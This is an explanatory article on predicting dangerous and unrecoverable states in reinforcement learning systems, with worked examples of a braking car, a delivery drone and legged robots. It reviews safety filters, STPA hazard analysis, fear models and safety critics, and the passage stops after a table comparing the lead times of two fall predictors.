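# Predicting the dangerous states that a reinforcement learning system's decisions may lead to

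## What a risk model predicts and what it is for

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system to make a series of decisions by trial and error. Engineers apply it to robots, vehicles and medical treatment, where some mistakes hurt people. A risk model takes the system's current state, or a state and a proposed action, and forecasts whether an accident will follow. The forecast has to come early because an accident often becomes unavoidable some time before it happens, while everything still looks normal.

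In reinforcement learning, the system that makes the decisions is called the agent, and everything outside it is the environment. At each time step the environment is in some state, which for a car might consist of its position, its speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle. The agent takes an action, such as pressing the brake, and the environment moves to a new state. The rule that picks an action in each state is the policy, usually a trained neural network. A sequence of states and actions is a trajectory. After each action the agent also receives a reward, a number that designers use to express what they want, and the rewards along a trajectory add up to the return. The aim of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*), which is the average return over all the trajectories the policy might produce, weighted by how likely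 each one is.

### Why a high average leaves room for disasters

A policy can have a high average reward and still occasionally lead to terrible outcomes. Suppose a cautious driving policy earns 100 points a trip and never crashes. A faster policy earns 110 points but crashes once in 10,000 trips, and the designers have set a crash penalty of 10,000 points. The faster policy averages about 109 points, so training selects it. The penalty would have to exceed roughly 100,000 points for the cautious policy to have the higher average, and the designers would need to know the crash rate to calculate that threshold.

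The average can mislead even when no single event is a catastrophe. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023) describes a game in which an agent starts with 100 points and bets on a coin. Heads adds 50% to its points and tails takes away 40%, so with a fair coin the expected gain is 5% a toss. After 100 tosses the expected holding is about 13,000 points. But a head and a tail together multiply the holding by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so an agent with 50 of each ends up with about half a point. A few very lucky runs account for nearly all of the average. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, conclude more generally that in such cases the expected value is uninformative about how one agent will fare over a long run. The same problem applies to a passenger in a car, whose safety depends on what happens to that car and not on the average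 over many cars.

Designers can change the objective, for example by maximising the return in the worst few per cent of cases or by subtracting a term for variability. *R2L* (2025) lists several criteria of this kind. Designers can also make the penalty for failure much larger. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) derives how large it must be in a deterministic environment for the best policy to avoid every avoidable failure. But training may not find the best policy, and an agent with no model of its surroundings has to experience some failures before it can learn from the penalty. So there is good reason to forecast failure separately, whatever the reward.

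### A car that has not crashed yet

A car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) on a straight road, 35 m from a wall, with no room to swerve. Its brakes can slow it by 5 m/s every second (5 m/s²). Its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice the braking rate, or 400 / 10 = 40 m, so it will hit the wall even if it brakes immediately.

The car will hit the wall whatever it does, even though it is still intact, on the road and may be within the speed limit. Under full braking it hits the wall after 2.59 s at about 7 m/s, and with anything less than full braking it hits sooner.

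The failure set contains the states that the designers declare unacceptable in advance. Here it is every state in which the car touches the wall, though for most real systems defining it takes more thought. A state is unrecoverable if it is outside the failure set but no available action can prevent failure. The car at 35 m is in such a state.

The horizon of a forecast is the number of steps ahead it reaches, or the equivalent time in seconds if the steps have a fixed length. From 35 m away, the car is 17.5 m from the wall after one second of full braking, or 15 m from it if it holds its speed. A forecast with a horizon of 1 s therefore contains no crash in either case, but one with a horizon of 2.6 s contains a crash whatever the car does. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) defines a state as "k-irrecoverable" if failure is bound to follow within k steps regardless of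 control. At ten decisions a second, 2.6 s is 26 steps, so the car at 35 m is 26-irrecoverable.

Thomas and colleagues use a similar example, with a pedestrian in place of the wall, and observe that the horizon need not be longer than the time the car takes to stop, which is 4 s at 20 m/s. If full braking does not lead to a crash within 4 s, the car has come to rest and the crash was avoidable. They warn against choosing a very long horizon, because a learned simulator uses its own slightly wrong predictions as input for the next step and the errors build up.

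Training also has a kind of horizon, because most methods multiply a reward by a discount factor slightly below one for each step of delay, so distant rewards count for less. Murphy notes that a factor of 0.95, with steps of 0.1 s, corresponds to looking about 2 s ahead. The penalty for a crash 26 steps away then counts for 0.95²⁶, or roughly a quarter, of its full size. A policy trained this way has only a weak incentive to act early enough to help.

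Failure can become unavoidable before it happens in other systems too. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated two-legged walker whose failure set includes rising above a certain height. If the walker pushes off too fast, nothing it does in the air can keep it below the limit. They also point out that researchers use "safe states" inconsistently. Some mean every state outside the failure set, which would include the car at 35 m, while others mean only the states from which failure is still avoidable. Unrecoverable states are also called "irrecoverable", "unviable" or "dead-end" states in the literature.

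### Will it fail, or must it fail?

A risk model may predict either how likely failure is if the system keeps following its current policy or whether any policy could still avoid failure. Papers do not always make clear which of these a model predicts.

With the wall moved back to 60 m, a car with a bad policy might hold its speed until the wall is 30 m away and then brake fully. It would cruise for 1.5 s, brake for 2 s and hit the wall at 10 m/s. Failure is certain if the car keeps to this policy, but a policy that braked now would stop it with 20 m to spare. At 35 m, the car would hit the wall under every policy, including this one. Whenever no policy can avoid failure, the present policy will fail too, but the present policy can also be about to fail in a state where a better one would not.

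The difference can be expressed in metres. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) defines a state's safety value as the closest the system ever comes to the failure set under the course of action that keeps it farthest away, with depth inside the set counted as negative. For the car, this is the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance, which is +20 m when the wall is 60 m away and −5 m when it is 35 m away. A negative value means the state is unrecoverable. *λ-Reachability* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, instead uses the worst point along the trajectory of one given policy, with the signs reversed. In the first paper's signs, the late-braking policy gives −10 m from both starting distances, because the car always starts braking 30 m from the wall and needs 40 m to stop.

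When chance plays a part, both answers become probabilities. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) trains a safety critic, a learned function that estimates the probability that the policy will fail later if it takes a given action in a given state. For avoidability, Eisele and colleagues call a state viable if some policy can stay out of the failure set for a fixed number of steps with a probability above a chosen level. On a road with patches of ice, the car's best achievable chance of stopping falls over a range of distances rather than at a sharp 40 m line, so somebody has to decide the lowest acceptable chance.

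Each answer has a weakness. A forecast about the present policy goes out of date when engineers retrain the policy. The set of states from which failure is avoidable depends on the brakes and the road, so retraining doesn't change it, but the car can still crash from one of those states if nothing on board makes it stop. The safety value also can't be the only thing the car optimises. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that always pursuing the lowest violation produces a purely safe policy, which neglects the task, such as driving to a destination.

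### Warning, overriding and testing

The simplest use of a forecast is to warn a person. Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, borrow a distinction from safety engineering between lagging indicators, which record past accidents, and leading indicators, which show a system moving towards a dangerous condition. A risk model is meant to supply a leading indicator. The person must also be able to act on the warning. Bragg and Habli give the example of a car that delays handing control to its driver until its speed and the conditions make the handover safe.

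A warning alone does not stop a dangerous action, and *Physical AI* (2026) argues that some component must have the authority to intervene. This component is a safety filter, which many papers call a shield. It checks each proposed action and replaces it if the forecast is too bad. Wang and colleagues divide the filter into a monitor that evaluates the proposed action, a fallback policy that can keep the system safe, and a scheme for intervening. The fallback policy is cautious and takes over when the filter intervenes. For the car, it is full braking.

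The filter has to judge the state that an action leads to, as well as the present one. At ten decisions a second and 20 m/s, the car covers 2 m between decisions. With 41 m left it can still stop, but if the filter lets it hold its speed for one more step, it will have 39 m left and be unable to stop in time. So the filter has to start braking when less than 42 m remains. Some filters switch completely to the fallback policy at this point. This interferes as little as possible until then, but can make the motion jerky if the driving policy keeps steering the system towards the limit. Others choose the safe action closest to the proposed one, which gives smoother corrections. The protection holds only if the system starts in a state from which the fallback policy works and if the filter rejects every action that would lead out of such states.

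Forecasts also help engineers choose what to test. If a policy fails once in 10,000 trips, random testing takes 10,000 trips on average to find a failure. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) instead searches for counterexamples, which are starting states from which the policy reaches the failure set, and then modifies the policy to remove them. A safety critic can direct that search towards the starting states with the worst scores.

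Three terms describe how well an alarm performs. A false alarm is an alarm for a failure that would not have happened. A missed failure is a failure that no alarm preceded. Lead time is the time between the first alarm and the failure it predicts. How much each one matters depends on how the alarm is used. A false alarm in testing wastes one simulated run, while in a safety filter it makes the car brake unnecessarily.

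Lead time can also overstate how useful a warning is. If an alarm sounds when the late-braking car is 60 m from the wall, the lead time is 3.5 s. But the car passes the 40 m mark after one second, and for the remaining 2.5 s the alarm is correct but too late to prevent the crash. A driver who takes longer than a second to react can only reduce the speed of the impact.

### Judging states outside experience

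All the figures for the car depend on its braking rate of 5 m/s². A risk model that learns from experience has to learn such facts from the trajectories it has seen. Suppose these all came from dry roads, and the car now meets ice, where it can brake at only 1 m/s². Its stopping distance is now 200 m. With the wall 60 m away, the model still predicts that the car will stop with 20 m to spare, when it actually needs another 140 m. The prediction itself may show no sign of the error.

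More data helps, but even toy problems need a lot of it. Eisele and colleagues needed 30,000 recorded steps to learn a simulator accurate enough to start from for a cart balancing a pole, which has one control, and 4 million for a walker, which has six. Even then, the data covered only part of the walker's possible states, and the method treats states where the simulator is too uncertain as states to avoid. Bragg and Habli doubt that designers can foresee every way a learning system might fail, so a list of conditions to collect data on will have gaps.

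The better a policy drives, the less data it provides about dangerous states. A competent policy seldom comes close to a crash, so its records contain thousands of hours of ordinary traffic and very few of the last seconds before an impact, when the risk model most needs to be accurate.

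## Deciding which states count as dangerous

The failure set was easy to write down for the car in front of the wall. It is harder for a drone that carries parcels through a forest, because engineers have to decide whether brushing a twig is a failure, how much worse it is to hit a walker, and how to detect either event in the sensor data. They have to settle this before they train a risk model, because the model learns to predict only what its labels mark as failure.

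Safety engineers distinguish a loss, such as an injury or a wrecked drone, from the dangerous condition that comes before it. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, defines a hazardous state as one that can lead to a loss under some conditions. A drone 10 cm from a tree is in a hazardous state because a gust could push it into the trunk. Being hazardous is a weaker condition than being unrecoverable, since the drone can still move away. If designers include hazardous states in the failure set, warnings come earlier, but many flights that end without a loss also count as failures.

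### From a written rule to a trained classifier

The simplest definition of failure is a condition that a program can check. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) had a simulated robot arm lift a green block from between two red ones. They counted a red block as fallen once it leaned to within 1 radian (about 57°) of the table. The arm could touch, push and tilt the red blocks as long as neither fell. This rule is unambiguous, but it needs the exact angle of each block, which a simulator provides and a real camera does not measure directly.

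A yes-or-no rule also treats all failures alike. Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, grade severity from none through low (a bump), medium (temporary damage) and high (permanent damage or serious injury) to fatal. Fiorino, Naeem and colleagues (2024), in *Defining a Metric-Driven Approach for Learning Hazardous Situations*, put such grades into a formula. If hₖ is the probability of reaching failure state k within a fixed number of steps and cₖ is its cost, then

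Hazard Indicator = Σ hₖ  and  Risk Indicator = Σ cₖhₖ.

Suppose a drone on one route has a 5% chance of scratching a propeller guard and no chance of hitting a person. On another route, it has a 2% chance of a scratch and a 0.1% chance of hitting a person. A scratch is given a severity of 1, and hitting a person a severity of 1,000. The Hazard Indicator is 5% for the first route and 2.1% for the second, so the second looks safer. The Risk Indicator is 0.05 for the first and 1.02 for the second, so the first looks safer. The Risk Indicator's ranking depends on the figure of 1,000, which somebody has to choose. Fiorino and colleagues tried both indicators on a 60-square grid with a three-step horizon, and warn that a much longer horizon can make them less useful.

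Cost functions are hard to write for complex tasks. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, give the example of self-driving, where the cost function would have to cover aggressive lane changes, risky overtaking and every other road user in the scene. They instead learn the cost from judgements of whole trajectories. This makes it difficult to tell which moments in a rejected trajectory were unsafe, a problem that *TraCeS* (2025) also addresses.

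Another option is a distance-like margin, a number that is positive outside the failure set and negative inside it. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) uses one for a robot arm that must avoid certain objects. The margin is the distance between the object and the nearest part of the arm, including anything the arm holds, minus the smallest distance allowed. With a limit of 5 cm, an arm 12 cm away has a margin of +7 cm, and an arm 3 cm away has a margin of −2 cm. The margin measures how close a safe state is to failure, but not whether failure can still be avoided. The car 35 m from the wall had a margin of 35 m and could not stop in time.

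There is no known formula for the distance to a spill, so Nakamura and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise spills in images. They recorded 1,300 trajectories of a real robot arm and an open bag of sweets. The arm moved at random in 1,000 of them, lifted the bag without spilling in 150, and spilled in the other 150. They labelled the visible failures by hand and trained the classifier to give a positive number for safe images and a negative one for failures. The training penalises any output that isn't at least a set distance from zero on the correct side, which stops the classifier from giving zero to everything.

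The safety filter built on this classifier cut the number of runs with a spill by 63.6% when it corrected a policy trained on bad demonstrations. Sweets still fell out in about a quarter of the 15 filtered runs. In all but one of those runs, the arm spilled less than 5% of the bag, whereas it frequently spilled about 85% without the filter. The yes-or-no label doesn't capture most of this improvement because it counts even a single spilled sweet as a failure.

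Unlike a distance, a classifier's output can also jump at the edge of the failure set. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025) describes a training penalty that makes the output change more gradually between failure and non-failure examples. A classifier trained on visible failures also detects only those. In one run of the block task, it detected a failure at step 28, when the red blocks had fallen, although Nakamura and colleagues' forecast had shown them as certain to fall since step 14.

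Labelling by hand is slow, so Tabbara and colleagues tested whether vision-language models, which take images and text as input, could do it. They gave eleven models 250 images of failures and 250 of safe states, with an instruction naming the objects to avoid. An image counted as a failure if the robot had disturbed a named object, even indirectly by pushing another object. The most accurate model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, labelled 75.8% of the images correctly but recognised only 56.4% of the failures. RoboBrain2.0-32B recognised 85.6% of the failures but also labelled most of the safe images as failures. Two models reached 50% accuracy by labelling all 500 images safe. Tabbara and colleagues kept the distance formula for training their own filter.

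The same scene can also be a failure for one user and acceptable to another. Tabbara and colleagues' filter uses a sentence such as "avoid the milk box" to determine which objects are forbidden. When they steered a robot arm towards an object in a grasping task, the arm hit forbidden objects in 26% of runs and permitted ones in 74%, so the filter was responding to the instruction. The arm hit forbidden objects more often, in 52% of runs, when the objects were absent from the filter's training.

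### Questions that produce a list

All these methods assume that someone already knows which failures to look for. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues offer eleven questions for designers who are drawing up the list:

1. What is the agent's goal?
2. What stands in its way while it learns the task?
3. What stands in its way once it has learned it?
4. Which situations must it avoid at all costs, and do they matter more than the goal?
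5. Which should it avoid if possible?
6. Are there other actors, and should the agent protect them or plan around them?
7. Can the agent change its environment, for better or worse?
8. Could its sensors be imprecise?
9. Could its actuators, such as motors, be imprecise?
10. Will the starting and final conditions ever differ?
11. Could the agent do the task better, and what would change?

They admit they have no tested method for the whole process and advise designers to revisit the list as new risks appear.

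They also examined how 72 papers from 2017 to 2022 model risk and counted 178 risk factors, with a median of two per paper. In 148 cases the harm fell mainly on the agent itself, in 20 on the environment and in only 10 on people or other agents. Sixty-seven of the risk factors had no real-world consequence because the task was abstract, and 22 could be fatal. The harm was immediate in 127 cases and delayed in 51.

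For each factor, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues also estimated how often the bad outcome follows an action that can cause it. For 112 factors, the outcome was certain to follow. Only four had a probability between 1% and 10%, and none was below 1%, though 35 could not be classified. A predictor that does well on problems like these has mostly been tested on dangers that follow immediately and with certainty from a wrong action. Its results are little evidence that it can predict rarer dangers, such as a gust that makes a normally safe turn fail once in a thousand flights.

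### Tracing accidents to unsafe actions

Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a more methodical way to build the list. It treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every part works. Leveson points out that software can cause a loss by doing exactly what its developers intended, if they misunderstood the situation it would run in.

Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands and what feedback they receive. For each command, they ask how it could be unsafe. For example, a car's brakes might not come on when there is an obstacle, might come on hard with a lorry close behind, or might come on too late or release too soon. The analysts look for possible causes of each unsafe control action, such as a wrong speed reading from a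 sensor, and write requirements to prevent them.

This is difficult to apply to a trained policy, because one neural network turns sensor readings directly into actions and an analyst cannot draw a separate component for, say, avoiding obstacles. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) divide the mission into subtasks instead of dividing the controller. They train the policy on the whole mission, to keep any behaviour that depends on the combination of subtasks, but test it on one subtask at a time. They find the subtasks by splitting the mission into phases, by grouping states in which the network's internal activity is similar, and by asking experts.

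The engineers then list the unsafe actions for each subtask and run perturbation tests, which disturb the system in a planned way to find out when those actions occur. The planned tests include sensor noise, a view up to 50% blocked, motor commands delayed by up to five time steps, fog, moving obstacles and wind of up to 40 mph (about 18 m/s). The engineers use the results to set limits on the conditions in which the policy may run, and to change the reward or the training conditions to address the weaknesses. After retraining, they repeat the analysis, starting from the subtasks, until the policy meets the safety criteria.

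### The drone in the forest

Senczyszyn and colleagues tried this on a simulated delivery drone. It had to stay at least 0.25 m from obstacles, keep below 15 m/s and deliver within 0.5 m of its target. They trained it for 20 million steps and split the mission into three parts: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. They report results only for obstacle avoidance, in which the drone had to get past an obstacle to reach a target on the other side.

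With one tree, the drone succeeded in every run in still air and in a 2.25 m/s breeze. Its success rate fell to 95% in wind of 4.5 m/s, 55% at 9 m/s and 40% at 18 m/s. With a cluster of three trees and no wind, the success rate was 90%. Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to one unsafe action, an avoidance manoeuvre of the wrong strength.

They write that the drone came closer to the tree than 0.25 m even in the 20 successful runs with one tree and no wind. A test that recorded only arrivals would have given it a perfect score. However, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025) state in *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, a set of slides on the same work, that the drone kept its minimum separation in this condition. The two accounts therefore conflict on the clearest example of a hazard that the success rate missed.

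The 2026 paper concludes that the policy is safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its training, with wind up to 4.5 m/s. The evidence for this is thin, because 20 successes in 20 runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14% (at 95% confidence), and the drone had already broken the separation rule in still air. As a remedy, the team added 3-million-step training stages with increasing wind and a penalty for coming too close to obstacles. The paper leaves out the results. The slides report that adding wind to the training raised the success rate from 55% to 95%, but give no new figure for separation.

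### A hazard table

An analysis must produce labels for states before a risk model can use it. The table below gives labels for a similar drone. The 0.25 m and 0.5 m limits come from the case study, and the other entries are illustrative.

| Unsafe action | Context | Resulting state | Observable sign | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not turn | Tree directly ahead | Drone hits the tree | Sudden deceleration, zero distance | Failure, medium severity |
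| Turns too weakly | Tree beside the path, crosswind | Drone passes too close | Distance below 0.25 m | Failure, low severity; cost grows as distance shrinks |
| Swerves | No obstacle, false sensor reading | Drone tips over and cannot recover | Tilt above 60° for one second | Failure, medium severity |
| Keeps descending | Person steps onto the landing spot | Drone strikes the person | Contact visible on video | Failure, up to fatal severity; a person checks the label |
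| Releases the parcel too early | Strong wind near the target | Parcel lands in the wrong place | Parcel more than 0.5 m from target | Mission failure, low severity |

A program can label the close pass and the misplaced parcel from measured distances. The strike on a person needs a classifier or a human reviewer, because a bump in the motion data could also come from a branch. The context matters for collecting data, because if no recorded flight includes a person on the landing spot, that row has no examples, however well the engineers have defined it.

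### The hazard nobody wrote down

Suppose the engineers label 1,000 test flights with this table. In 40 of them, the drone hits a tree. In 10 others, it flies low over a bridle path, a horse bolts and the rider falls. In those 10 flights, the drone touches nothing, never comes within 0.25 m of an obstacle and delivers its parcel, so the engineers label all 10 as safe.

According to these labels, a risk model that predicts exactly the 40 tree strikes has no false alarms and no missed failures, but it has missed 10 of the 50 harmful flights. It has also learned to predict that flying low over horses is safe, so its forecasts in those states are wrong with high confidence. Collecting more flights under the same labelling rules doesn't help, and testing on new flights doesn't reveal the error, because the test labels have the same omission.

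The survey's question about other actors might have led analysts to consider the horse. STPA might have too, depending on how carefully they worked. Senczyszyn and colleagues list injury to a person among their losses, but their hazards cover only failures to keep clear of obstacles, reach the target or recover from a manoeuvre. None of these describes a drone that hurts someone from several metres away.

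### Does structured analysis find more?

Supporters of STPA reply that a methodical search finds hazards that testing would miss, because analysts can consider unsafe actions that have never occurred. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) claim that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the accident scenarios those methods found, and many more. They helped develop STPA, so independent evidence carries more weight. Teikari's 2014 review of hazard analysis for nuclear control systems also reports that STPA found faults in some systems that traditional methods had missed.

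*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) reports an experiment in which 21 students applied STPA and two older methods to a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The older methods were fault tree analysis, which works back from an accident to its causes, and failure modes and effects analysis, which works forward from the ways each component can fail. Using STPA, the students identified more distinct software safety requirements but took longer. The experiment did not check how many of these requirements would have prevented an accident.

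STPA can miss problems. *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, describes how in 2010 Daniel Jackson applied a different analysis to an example from a book by Leveson and found problems that STPA had missed. Jan Sanders then began a third analysis and found more problems that Jackson's analysis also seemed to have missed.

All of these comparisons are between forms of analysis, so they don't show how analysis compares with testing. The evidence is weaker still for learned systems. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) noted that without a systematic review it was unclear how effective the adapted versions of STPA were. They proposed their own version, DeepSTPA, which also looks for hazards in how developers collect data and train the model. STPA also takes time. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) describes three analysts who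 met regularly from February to August 2023 to complete two STPA analyses of reinforcement learning for insulin injection.

The drone study supports the narrower claim that writing down a separation limit gave the engineers something to check besides arrival, and that planned wind tests exposed a weakness that had not appeared in still air. But an ordinary test programme that varied the wind and recorded distances could have done both. Senczyszyn and colleagues had no comparison group, and they acknowledge that their method cannot guarantee a complete list. A fair test would give an analysis team and a testing team the same trained policy and the same number of hours, then count how many of the hazards each team reports turn out to be real.

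## Training a predictor on episodes that ended in failure

Engineers can train a risk model if they can tell from a recording whether the system failed. They run the system many times and record each run, called an episode, from start to finish. They then label each state 1 if the system entered the failure set within the next H steps and 0 otherwise. A classifier, usually a neural network, learns to predict the label from the state. This method, called horizon labelling, requires recorded failures but no equations for the system's motion.

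H determines how useful the warning can be. The late-braking car that starts 60 m from the wall makes ten decisions a second and crashes at step 35, but the crash is unavoidable from step 10. With H = 20, the first state labelled 1 comes at step 15, so even a classifier that learned these labels perfectly would warn half a second too late to prevent the crash. With H = 35, every state in the episode is labelled 1, including early ones from which a better policy would have stopped easily.

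### The fear model

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, used such a classifier to stop agents from repeating disasters. They worked with the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the action value of each available action, which is the return the agent can expect after taking that action in the present state. A DQN trains on stored experience, and as the agent learns to avoid disasters, examples of them become a tiny part of that experience. The network's estimates for those states then get worse, and the agent starts entering them again.

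They showed this with a simple game. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1, moves 0.01 to the left or right at each step with some random noise, and earns more reward the higher it stands. Going past either end is fatal. A good policy only has to turn back before the top. A DQN learned one quickly, but with further training it began to move right every time and went over the edge.

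Lipton and colleagues' remedy is a second network, the fear model, with its own memory. After each catastrophe, the algorithm puts the last k states in a danger buffer and the earlier states of the episode in a safe buffer. Half of every training batch comes from each buffer, so old catastrophes never disappear from the training data. The fear model's output F(s) is the predicted probability of a catastrophe within k steps of state s. The DQN normally adjusts its action values towards a target made up of the reward r and the best action value in the next state s′. Lipton and colleagues subtract the predicted danger from this target:

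target = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

Here Q is the action value, the maximum is over the next actions a′, and λ sets the size of the penalty. In the hill game λ was 40, so a next state with a predicted danger of 0.5 lowered the target by 20, while the reward for one step was at most 1.

With the fear model, every agent in the hill game stopped dying within 14 runs. Simply showing the DQN its catastrophes more often did not help. In three Atari games, where each lost life counted as a catastrophe, the fear model raised scores. The agent also lost fewer lives in *Asteroids*, but in *Seaquest* it lost them at about the same rate as before. Lipton and colleagues suggest the agent may have been trading lives for points.

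They also ran into the problem of a short horizon in Cart-Pole, where a moving cart balances a pole. With the short horizon they tried first, some agents survived for millions of steps, while others kept failing. In the bad runs, the fear model's output rose above zero only in the last five moves, when it was too late to correct the cart's course. In the better runs, the output was often between 0.1 and 0.5, which distinguished mild danger from certain failure. They settled on a horizon of 20 steps.

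Penalising danger could also make the agent too cautious. Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward this can lose when rewards are between 0 and 1. If the best policy is in the danger zone at most a fraction ε of the time, penalising danger with an accurate fear model lowers the average reward per step by at most λε. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 1%, the loss is at most 0.005. With λ = 40 and the same ε, the limit rises to 0.4, so the guarantee is weak when the penalty is large.

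### Learning without certainly safe examples

A state labelled 0 may still be dangerous, because the system may have avoided failure by luck. Zhang and Guo (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, point out that it is hard to judge whether a state-action pair will never lead to failure. They therefore don't label any pairs as safe. Their classifier compares pairs from trajectories that ended in failure with pairs from all trajectories.

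Suppose the records contain a particular pair 1,000 times, and 200 of those occurrences were in trajectories that failed. The pair then appears 200 times among the failing examples and 1,000 times in the general sample. An ideal classifier gives the probability that an occurrence belongs to the failing examples as F = 200/1,200, or one sixth. The risk follows from

risk = F / (1 − F) = 0.2,

which is the pair's actual failure rate. F can never exceed 0.5, because every failing occurrence is also in the general sample, so Zhang and Guo restrict the classifier's output to that range.

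The formula works only if the two groups keep their natural proportions. If 5% of all recorded pairs come from failing trajectories and engineers train on equal numbers from each group, the calculated risk is 20 times too high.

While the agent is learning, Zhang and Guo subtract a multiple of the predicted risk from the reward and stop a trajectory when the risk passes 0.9. To estimate how early a trajectory stops, they assume that risk rises linearly until failure. If it starts at 0.1 and the failure would come at step 100, the trajectory stops at step 88.

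They tested the method on four simulated robots, with three runs of a million steps on each. For a given number of failures, it earned slightly less reward on two of the robots than Thomas and colleagues' method, which uses a learned simulator, and more on the other two. It clearly beat two methods that had no simulator. These comparisons don't show whether the predicted risks were correct. The published algorithm stores only the last pair before each failure, although the derivation calls for pairs from the whole failing trajectory. If the experiments followed the algorithm as printed, the classifier learned to recognise only the final step before a failure, not the steps leading up to it.

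### A safety critic for a walking robot

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) applies horizon labelling to a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. The horizon is "receding" because the window of H steps moves forward with the robot. The labels are the reverse of those above. A label of 1 means the robot stays safe for the next H steps, and 0 means it fails. In the main version, the critic takes a state and an action and produces a score h. The formula 1/(1 + e⁻ʰ) turns the score into a probability of staying safe, so a higher score means a safer state.

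The first part of the training loss penalises predictions that differ from the labels. Ju and colleagues multiply the penalty for an unsafe example by 0.95ⁿ, where n is the number of steps until the failure. The weight is 0.77 at 5 steps before a fall, 0.28 at 25 steps and 0.08 at 50 steps. Earlier examples count for less because a state a full second before a fall may have been harmless, while a state just before it is almost certainly part of the fall.

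The second part, the temporal-consistency loss, links each state to the next one. Ordinary classification treats states separately, so two states a fiftieth of a second apart could get very different scores. For examples labelled safe, the rule is

h(next) ≥ h(now) − 0.5 × (h(now) − m),

where m is a safety margin of 0.5. A state with a score of 2.5 is 2 above the margin, so the next score may be at most 1 lower, or 1.5. If the critic gives the next state 1.2, the loss adds a penalty of 0.3. For unsafe examples, Ju and colleagues explain that the score should keep falling, but the formula they print only limits how fast it can rise. Two smaller penalties discourage abrupt changes in the score and overly large network weights.

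Like Lipton and colleagues, they keep safe and unsafe examples in separate buffers. Each batch takes 20% of its examples from the safe buffer and 80% from the unsafe one, however rare failures have become.

They also train an ensemble of five critics and combine their predictions pessimistically using conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst X% of cases. They set X to 40, so the CVaR is the average of the two lowest predictions. If the critics give probabilities of staying safe of 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.40, the ordinary average is 0.76 and the CVaR is 0.50. They also use disagreement among the critics as a sign that a state is unfamiliar.

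Their safety filter calculates how the critic's score changes with the action, then makes the smallest change to the action that it estimates will satisfy the temporal-consistency rule. Greater disagreement within the ensemble makes the forecast more pessimistic, but it also relaxes this rule, which weakens the correction. Another loss trains the policy to choose actions close to the filtered ones, so that the filter has less to correct.

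Ju and colleagues trained the robot on flat ground and tested it in simulation on flat and uneven ground. In one test they added large random errors to the motor commands, and in another they disturbed the robot's motion twice as strongly as usual. They varied how often each disturbance occurred. With no filter, the success rate collapsed even when errors in the motor commands were infrequent. The new filter had the highest success rates overall, ahead of one based on a neural control barrier function, a learned safety score that constrains only the next step. The paper reports these results as curves.

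They compared horizons of 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps. With a horizon of 1, the robot failed more often under strong disturbances. With a horizon of 50, the filter intervened too often, which lowered the reward and, in some tests, the success rate. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, gave the most consistent results. However, their list of settings gives the horizon as 5, so it is unclear which value they used in the main experiments.

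### How long before the fall?

An alarm half a second before a fall may leave time to recover, but Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) designed the predictor in *SafeFall* to raise its alarm later, when a humanoid robot can no longer avoid falling. The alarm switches control to a second policy that protects the robot's head, hands and joints during the impact. A false alarm would make a stable robot fall deliberately, so the researchers tried to keep false alarms very rare.

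The dataset contained 81,920 simulated trajectories in which the robot was disturbed with pushes, slips, trips, sensor noise, delays and altered physical properties. The first two thirds of each trajectory were labelled safe, and the last 100 ms before impact were labelled falling. The part in between was left out of the training because nobody could say exactly when the fall became unavoidable.

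The position of the second boundary determined the lead time. When the falling label began 100 ms before impact, the average lead time was 0.29 s and the predictor misclassified 0.04% of stable states. At 400 ms, these figures rose to 0.70 s and 0.16%. When they labelled the whole last third as falling, with no ambiguous part, the lead time was 1.22 s, but the predictor misclassified 4.1% of stable states, or about two errors a second at 50 predictions a second. The paper's text gives a lead time of 0.41 s for the 100 ms boundary, but its table gives that figure for 200 ms.

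Ju and colleagues trained a SafeFall-style predictor for their four-legged robot, using the 100 ms boundary, and compared it with their own critic:

| Measure | Ground | Receding-horizon critic | SafeFall-style predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average lead time | Flat | 30.0 steps (0.60 s) | 12.1 steps (0.24 s) |
| Average lead time | Uneven | 24.8 steps (0.50 s) | 16.8 steps (0.34 s) |
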